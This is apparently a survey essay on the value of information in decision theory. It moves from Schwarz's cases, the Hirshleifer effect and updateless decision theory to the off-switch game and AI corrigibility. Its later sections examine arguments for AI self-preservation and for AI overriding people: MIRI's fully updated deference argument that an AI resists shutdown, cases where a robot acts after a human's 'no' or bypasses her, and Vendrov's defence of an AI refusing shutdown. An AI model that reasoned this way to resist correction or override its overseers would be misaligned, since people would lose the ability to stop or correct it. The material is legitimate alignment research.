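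Schwarz's case Rain challenges the argument. An agent will choose between a black box and a white box, and can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if it expected her to look, or $2 in the white box if it expected her not to. The other box is empty. She thinks the two predictions are equally likely.

If she doesn't look, she takes the white box, which is worth 0.5 × 2 = $1, against 0.5 × 1 = $0.50 for the black one. If she looks, she becomes confident that the predictor expected her to look, so she takes the black box. But before she looks, her probability for that prediction is still a half. A causal decision theorist doesn't raise it when she supposes that she looks, because looking can't affect the prediction. She therefore values looking at $0.50 and refuses to find out about the weather.

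If the states are the two ways of filling the boxes, both of Skyrms's conditions hold here. A dollar is worth the same to her in rain or sun, and the weather doesn't affect what a box with given contents pays. The problem is his separate premise that the experiment doesn't affect the state. Looking doesn't affect the boxes, but it is evidence about them, and that is enough to make the proof fail. Schwarz attributes the failure to a violation of his own condition that the probability of each finding must not depend on the agent's choice. The probability of rain doesn't depend on whether she looks, but she also learns that she looked, which she couldn't have learned without looking.

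A defender of Skyrms can restrict the theorem to cases in which looking is not itself evidence about the state. The restricted theorem still covers ordinary experiments. The defender can also argue that learning about the weather did not cause the loss, since the agent would have lost just as much by looking at a blank wall if the predictor had been watching for that instead.

Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, had already studied acts of this kind, called symptomatic acts, which are evidence for states they have no tendency to cause. Maher shows that if such an act might influence later choices, then by causal decision theory's own standards, it can be better not to use the theory in those choices. In Rain, the agent now wants her later self to take the white box, but knows that her later self will prefer the black one. An agent who expects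 to keep following the theory may therefore refuse a free observation, and may even take one box in Newcomb's problem.

For example, suppose she thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. After choosing, but before opening anything, she can bet that it is empty, winning $1,000 if she is right and losing $10,000 if she is wrong. If she takes both boxes, she will be 99% sure that it is empty and will accept the bet. If she takes only the opaque box, she will decline. By her current probabilities, the bet has an expected loss of $4,500, which outweighs the $1,000 she gains by taking both boxes, so she takes only one.

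Here the later self maximizes expected utility, as Good requires, but using probabilities that reflect the evidence from her earlier act, which the earlier calculation leaves out. Maher also shows that, under causal decision theory, free observation is always permissible if the agent can control her future choices. In Rain she could resolve to look and then take the white box whatever she sees, which is worth $1, the same as not looking. This fits Ye's principle that evidence can't harm someone who sticks to the plan that looked best beforehand.

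Some causal decision theorists would instead amend the theory to permit an act only if no alternative seems better, supposing that the agent performs it. If the agent supposes that she looks, she expects $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one, so not looking seems no better and looking becomes permissible. Not looking is also permissible, because the white box holds $2 on the supposition that she doesn't look.

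In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist works out which of two boxes the agent would take if she had no evidence favouring either, and puts $1 in that one. A bystander who saw this offers her a note, 90% reliable, naming the box with the dollar. She expects $1 if she leaves the note unread and $0.90 if she reads and follows it. Good's formula would value choosing now at only $0.50, because it uses the expected value of each box separately, and each is as likely as the other to hold the dollar. This ignores that whichever box she picks without reading the note will be the right one. One answer is that she should notice which box she is about to take before she unfolds the note. She would then be certain where the dollar was, so the note could no longer mislead her.

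### News that arrives before the bargain

Even without a predictor, looking can change what other people do, because they can respond to the evidence. Suppose a valley farmer will harvest 100 units of grain in a dry year and nothing in a wet one, while a hill farmer will harvest 100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one. Dry and wet years are equally likely, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the amount of grain he or she eats. If they agree in advance to share equally, each gets 50 units for certain, a utility of $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$.

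Now suppose a perfect forecast becomes public before the farmers can agree to share. The farmer who is about to have 100 units has no reason to share, so each farmer's expected utility before the forecast is $\tfrac12\sqrt{100} + \tfrac12\sqrt{0} = 5$. A guaranteed 25 units would give the same utility, so each would give up as much as half of a guaranteed 50 units to keep the forecast from coming out.

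Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, argued that a community of risk-averse traders would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, credits Jacques Drèze with seeing the possibility first. In Good's terms the forecast isn't free, because it takes away the farmers' option to insure each other.

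The harm depends on timing. If the farmers have already signed their agreement, the forecast does them no harm. It could also help if they still had time to plant a different crop. Hirshleifer accepts that in an economy with production, such gains must be weighed against the lost insurance.

He also contrasts public news with private news. In his numerical example, identical traders hold claims to corn, each of which pays out in only one of two states. If one trader alone learns the state, she can sell the claims she knows are worthless. Before she learns it, this prospect raises her expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, but she gains only what the others lose. If everyone learns the state together, prices adjust, nobody trades, and expected utility stays at 9.54.

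Genetic testing may be a practical case. Hatchondo cites a survey of relatives of people with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer linked to the gene BRCA1, in which 57% declined a free test. The possibility of losing health insurance was one of the listed reasons against testing, so at most 57% declined for that reason. In one case of Hatchondo's own model, information helps people insure one another. Traders disagree about how well an asset will pay, which discourages them from sharing risks, and better information brings their beliefs closer together.

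### Being known to be informed

If only the valley farmer sees the forecast and nobody knows that she has, she declines to share in a dry year and keeps her 100, and she shares in a wet year and gets 50. Her expected utility is (10 + 7.07)/2 ≈ 8.54, higher than the 7.07 she would get without the forecast. The hill farmer's expected utility falls to about 3.54.

Even if the hill farmer knows only that she has seen the forecast, and not what it was, he can reason that she will agree to share only when she is about to have nothing. In that case he is about to have 100, so he refuses. No agreement is possible, and both expect 5.

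Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, traces the claim that information can hurt a player to a comparison between the equilibria of two games, one in which she has the information and one in which she lacks it. The other players know which game they are in, so the comparison also changes what they know about her. Neyman embeds both situations in one larger game, so that her information changes while everyone else's stays the same, and shows that she can't be worse off at equilibrium. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, similarly explain that a player may prefer not to receive information because the others would know that she was receiving it. Secret evidence keeps its value, but secrecy may be hard to arrange. For example, an insurer who knows that secret genetic tests are available may become suspicious of everyone who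 wants a large policy.

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player isn't harmed when her opponent knows she is informed. Lehrer and Rosenberg note that more information never lowers the equilibrium payoff of the player who gets it. She can still play as if she didn't have it, and her opponent can then do no more damage than before. The farmers' case differs because both gain from an agreement, and one farmer's knowledge destroys it.

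London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, ask whether people in conflict also gain by getting clearer about what they want. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange until they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. They model getting clearer as splitting an act into finer versions whose values the agent doesn't yet know, and they assume that she expects no change in value on average. In a zero-sum game with two acts per player, if one player splits an act like this, the expected total payoff in the best equilibrium rises above zero. In a symmetric bargaining problem, both sides expect to gain if they might turn out to weight the parts of the prize differently.

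The result for games holds only if the players think their interests may turn out not to be perfectly opposed, which excludes chess and poker. It also concerns the players' total payoff, so it doesn't guarantee that the player who does the refining ends up better off. Unlike Good's free evidence, refinement adds new acts to choose from, some of which both players may prefer.

### Choosing a policy from the prior

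In counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment Vladimir Nesov published in 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor tells her so and asks for the money.

Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. But an agent who conditionalizes on tails gives no weight to the $10,000, so she refuses, because paying now would cost her $100 and bring her nothing. The predictor can foresee this, so she wouldn't have received anything on heads either, and her expected payoff before the toss is 0. If she could bind herself to an answer before learning how the coin landed, she would agree to pay, and she would spend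 up to $4,950 to be able to do so.

Good's proof assumes that what the agent does after one finding doesn't affect her payoff after another, so she can pick the best act for each finding separately. That assumption fails here, and no policy achieves both the best result on heads ($10,000) and the best result on tails (losing nothing).

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells the agent to choose a whole policy, or plan, by her prior probabilities and then do whatever it prescribes for the evidence she gets. She picks the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

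$$\sum_i P(H_i)\, u(\pi, H_i).$$

The utility depends on the whole policy, including the parts she never has to carry out, so the $10,000 counts in favour of paying. The agent still uses evidence, since her policy can include different acts for different findings. But she no longer updates the probabilities she uses to judge policies. Since looking only adds to the available policies, free evidence can't lower the value of her best policy, as long as other people respond only to what she would do and not to whether she looked.

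If the agent peeks, the policy of taking only the opaque box whatever she sees is worth $990,000, the same as taking it without looking. She therefore loses nothing by looking if she would leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing that the opaque box is empty. A more tempting policy is to take only the opaque box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Either prediction would come true under that policy, so the predictor's accuracy alone doesn't determine what the policy is worth.

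Choosing by policy doesn't help when others respond to the looking itself. In Rain, if the predictor is nearly always right, a policy of looking and taking the black box earns about $1, while not looking and taking the white box earns about $2. An updateless agent refuses to look because the predictor in effect pays her not to. The valley farmer could save her agreement by adopting a policy of always sharing the forecast, but only if the hill farmer could tell that this was her policy.

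Critics object that the updateless agent hands over $100 when she is certain she will get nothing for it. Defenders answer that people with her policy do better on average, and that anyone who knew of the offer in advance would want to have that policy. Critics can accept this and still deny that paying is rational. They argue that it may be sensible to take a pill that makes one pay in such situations, even if the payment itself is not sensible. The same disagreement arose over the risk-weighted agent who sticks to her plan, but it is sharper here because the payment can no longer do her any good.

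The advice also depends on which prior the agent uses. She should pay if her prior probability of heads was above 1/101, or about 1%. If her prior already includes the news that the coin landed tails, she should refuse, so the theory has to specify how early a prior to use. This is harder to settle if the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. The digit was never a matter of chance, so the agent has to decide whether to judge policies as she would have before calculating it. She may also have to consider a second predictor, who rewards people on heads only if they would have refused on tails. If her prior made the two predictors equally likely and she couldn't tell them apart, the possible rewards would cancel out and she should keep her $100.

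## Why an AI unsure of human preferences might accept being switched off

An AI that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can rarely achieve the goal once it is off. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to remove this incentive by adjusting the AI's goal, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) proposed making the AI unsure of its goal instead. Suppose it aims to give a human what she wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. Her reaching for the switch is evidence that it was about to do something she doesn't want, and an agent that satisfies Good's premises is never worse off in expectation for having evidence.

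### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an act that has utility $U$ for a human. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing her (for example, by disabling the switch), which pays $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which pays 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the act and letting her decide. If she allows the act, the payoff is $U$, and if she switches the robot off, the payoff is 0.

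The robot's aim is to maximize her utility, so both players receive the same payoff.

A rational human allows the act exactly when $U$ is at least 0. Deferring therefore pays $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise, which is $\max(U, 0)$. Without her, the robot can get only the better of the average of $U$ and 0. The first theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is that deferring is never worse:

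$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0).$$

Whatever $U$ is, $\max(U,0)$ is at least $U$ and at least 0, so its average is at least the average of $U$ and at least 0. This is Good's inequality for a choice between two acts, with a test that reveals whether $U$ is positive. Deferring is strictly better if the robot gives nonzero probability both to $U$ being positive and to $U$ being negative.

Russell illustrates the theorem with Rob, a robot assistant that could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that $U$, the booking's value to Alice, is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and a booking she approves is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from the 40% chance that Alice prevents a booking worth −20 on average.

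### Humans who make mistakes

The theorem depends on the human's decision being connected to $U$. If lightning might hit the switch at random, leaving the switch exposed would yield a mixture of $U$ and 0, which is never worth more than the better of acting and switching off. Most people's decisions are more informative than lightning but less reliable than those of the rational human in the theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

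They model a fallible human as someone who mostly errs when little is at stake. She allows the act with probability $\pi(U) = 1/(1 + e^{-U/\beta})$, where a higher $\beta$ means more errors. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then deferring beats the robot's best alternative by

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] \;-\; |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

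Here $\pi'(U)$ is the rate at which her probability of allowing the act rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure of $U$ and her decisions track it closely. The second is the loss her overruling would cause if it had nothing to do with $U$. If the robot is certain of $U$, the first term is zero, so it defers only if she never errs.

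If a designer therefore makes the robot as unsure as possible by having it treat a customer's signals as noisier than they are, it learns too little from them and serves her worse. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, this loss grows with the number of acts the robot can choose from. Obedience can also make a robot less useful. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Smitha Milli and colleagues that a robot with a good model of an imperfectly rational person can serve her better by acting on her underlying preferences than by following her orders.

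### Deferring is not the same as learning

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why an AI might not defer, one of which is that it may not meet Good's premises about the agent. Designers might build an AI that gives extra weight to bad outcomes or has imprecise probabilities, because many people have these attitudes and may want an AI to share them. An AI may also doubt that it will conditionalize. Both conditionalizing and approximating it are computationally intractable in general, and an advanced AI would know that it is a physical system that can malfunction.

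The objection applies when the AI hears the human's answer and then chooses for itself. If her answer instead takes effect automatically, the AI makes no later choice that it could distrust. And if she never errs, deferring does at least as well as either alternative whatever $U$ is, so even an AI with risk-weighted preferences or imprecise probabilities has no reason to refuse. Neth accepts that the two versions of the game have different problems.

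The other reason applies even to an AI that meets all of Good's premises. Good's agent hears the evidence and then picks from all its original options. An AI that defers gives up the option of going ahead after hearing "no". That option can have value only if the human might err. Rob could mishear Alice, or Alice could lie or deceive herself about what she wants.

Suppose Rob is now more confident and thinks that $U$ lies between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and deferring to a perfect Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If Alice's answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, deferring is worth

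$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 \;-\; 0.1\,\varepsilon\times 5 \;=\; 40.5 - 41\varepsilon,$$

which falls below 40 once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7. Hearing Alice's answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book even after a "no". A refusal would leave a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, and she would gain much more in that case than she would lose in the other. So the evidence does no harm, as Good's theorem requires, but deferring does.

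The more confident Rob is, the fewer errors it takes to make asking a bad idea:

| Range of $U$ | Booking without asking | Deferring to a perfect Alice | Error rate above which booking is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

Neth points out that one can construct such a case for any error rate above zero. Designers could try to make Rob ignore the possibility of misleading answers, but an AI that modeled people so poorly would do badly at many tasks, such as negotiation.

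An AI arguably shouldn't defer to unreliable signals, just as the car shouldn't obey the toddler, and Neth agrees that Rob's refusal to ask is reasonable if its prior probabilities are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, because the AI would defer whenever it was about to get them wrong. If its deference depends on its prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which may be just as hard. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, likewise warn that such an AI may ignore instructions if its prior is inaccurate, which is when people most need to correct it. Russell imagines an AI with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it were confident enough that people wouldn't mind, it might go ahead without asking.

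### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption and show that an AI may then bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In their main example, a human asks an AI to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI writes code that is equally likely to be legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it pays 0:

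| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the AI always waits for permission. On version 1.0, the human expects running the code to be worth −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she expects it to be worth 2, so she agrees. This policy is worth 1 overall. The pair can do better if the AI runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average. When the AI waits, she knows the code is modern, so she agrees on version 2.0 and gets 5, and refuses on version 1.0 and gets 0, for an average of 2.5. This policy is worth (1 + 2.5)/2 = 7/4, which is the best the pair can do.

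If the AI could tell her which code it had written, it could always wait and the pair would get 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can pass on everything it observes never needs to bypass the human. The same is true if it has no relevant information that she lacks.

Garber and colleagues find that giving the human better information can move the AI further from always deferring. In one variant, the operating system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the human sees only the first digit, the best joint policy has the AI always wait, and it is worth 1. If she sees the full number, the best policy has the AI run one of its two types of code without asking. That policy is worth 4/3, while always waiting would be worth only 7/6.

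More information never lowers the best joint payoff in these games, provided that the less informative observations are, in a suitable sense, a noisier version of the more informative ones. This extends Blackwell's theorem to two players with the same payoff, who avoid the harm that information can cause between competitors. The result doesn't determine whether the AI will defer more, because new information can make it worthwhile for the AI to wait either more or less. Limiting how much the AI can communicate can also reduce deference.

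In these examples, the AI raises the human's expected payoff by bypassing her. Garber and colleagues say this is still a concern because the payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Their model has a single round in which asking is free, and most of their results are about the best joint policies, which a real AI and human may not find.

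### When the AI has nothing left to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that their model is also limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it could and then decide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, has turned this into a general objection called the problem of fully updated deference.

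*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that has three hypotheses about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. All three are wrong. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The AI takes the programmer's reaction as evidence against blue paperclips, but it doesn't know which of the other two hypotheses is true. If it had to choose now between guessing and letting people take over, it might let them take over, since they know what they want.

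2. It has a better option, which is to stay on, find out whether people prefer red paperclips or yellow staples, and then make those. It expects to make far more of them than people would.

3. Once it has settled on red paperclips, it has no further reason to defer. People may still protest, but it has already taken into account everything their protests could teach it.

4. It can foresee all this, so it has a reason to resist being switched off from the start.

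The AI has reason to defer because of the value of what it still has to learn, and that value shrinks to nothing as it learns. In the off-switch game, the two sides of the first theorem become equal once the AI is sure of $U$. Even without certainty, if no further observation would help, the AI will act on the average of its remaining hypotheses as though that were a fixed goal. If the truth was never among its hypotheses, no amount of evidence will lead it there. Good's theorem also gives the AI a reason to resist being switched off, because an AI that can gather free evidence before acting would rather do so, and it can't if it is off.

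If designers tried to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn about human values from what people do, the AI would also learn nothing from seeing someone reach for the switch, and so would have no reason to defer.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports Russell's reply that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its prior assigned zero probability to every better hypothesis. He added that if the prior missed human values by only 0.1%, people would probably still do much better with the AI than without it. Yudkowsky answered that every learning rule anyone knows how to state would end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that people never needed to switch off, but the AI still wouldn't let them do so.

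Ivan Vendrov defends the uncertainty approach by considering an AI that refuses to be switched off even though its prior gives some probability to what people really want. Such an AI must believe that switching it off would be worse for people by their own standards. If it is right, they should be glad that it refuses. If it is wrong, then it has false beliefs despite its great abilities, which would be a problem for almost any approach to alignment. Vendrov concludes that the real difficulties are getting the prior right and the competitive disadvantage of building an AI that keeps its beliefs accurate, but doesn't claim that the approach will overcome them.

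Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented that many people want an AI to accept correction because they don't expect to get the prior right. They had hoped that uncertainty would spare them from solving that problem, so they can't accept a defence that assumes it is solved. In Christiano's view, the approach could still help if AIs remain far from having learned everything they can, or if research on human values keeps pace with AI. I think his comment shows why Vendrov's defence doesn't rescue the original argument. The off switch is there in case the designers got something wrong, and Vendrov's defence sets aside the most important possible mistake, a wrong prior.

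Causal influence diagrams can show why an AI would listen to a human and why it might stop. They have a node for each uncertain quantity, for the agent's decision and for its utility, with arrows from causes to effects and from observations to the decision. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) proves a criterion for which observations can have positive value in a single decision. The decision must not affect the observed quantity, and information must be able to flow from that quantity to some part of the utility that the decision does affect, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. Information can flow along arrows in either direction. If two arrows on a path point into the same node, that node blocks the flow unless the agent observes it or something it affects. Any other node on the path blocks the flow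 if the agent observes it. In the off-switch game, the human's preferences influence both her instruction and the utility of the act. Information can flow from the instruction back to her preferences and on to the utility, so the instruction can be worth observing. If the AI already observes her preferences, they block this path and the instruction has no value. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) applies a related criterion to an AI that receives a series of orders and finds that these can also be valuable. But the arrows don't show how the agent will use what it observes, and *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) notes that the method can't determine whether the agent will respond appropriately.

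### Making deference a separate objective

In the off-switch game, the robot defers only as a way of getting the human what she wants. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes making deference an objective of its own that outranks the task. The AI's utility is a weighted sum of five parts. In order of priority, these are waiting for the human's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The first part is +1 if the AI waits and −1 if it acts without permission or switches itself off. If the weights are $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ and the task utility always lies between $-B$ and $B$, one of the conditions on the weights is

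$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\,\alpha_5.$$

The AI gains $2\alpha_1$ on the first part by waiting. The right-hand side is half of the most it could lose on truthfulness, side effects and the task together, so the gain is larger than any possible loss. Waiting is therefore best whatever the AI believes about human values, even after it has learned everything it could.

This guarantee can reduce the payoff only slightly. In the hotel example with a 2% error rate, Rob would always ask, which would lower the payoff by about 0.3 out of 40. In the file-deletion game, an AI that can't communicate gets 1 instead of 7/4 if it always waits. But Nayebi's version of the game lets the AI send messages, so it could say which code it had written and then wait without lowering the payoff.

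The proof that the AI waits doesn't require a rational human, so the AI would also wait for the toddler. To show that people benefit, Nayebi needs two more conditions, which Carey and Everitt had introduced. First, the human must be vigilant, meaning that she switches the AI off whenever her information should lead her to expect that letting it continue would be worse. Second, switching it off at the start must not be harmful in expectation. Carey and Everitt included a condition like the second because an AI could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

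Nayebi also assumes that the AI has these five objectives, at least approximately. If it learns them or plans imperfectly, the bound on its probability of breaking the safety rules in a single round grows in proportion to the errors. How to train a current language model to have these objectives is an open question. If someone tampers with the AI afterwards, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever break the rules, although an auditor can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.
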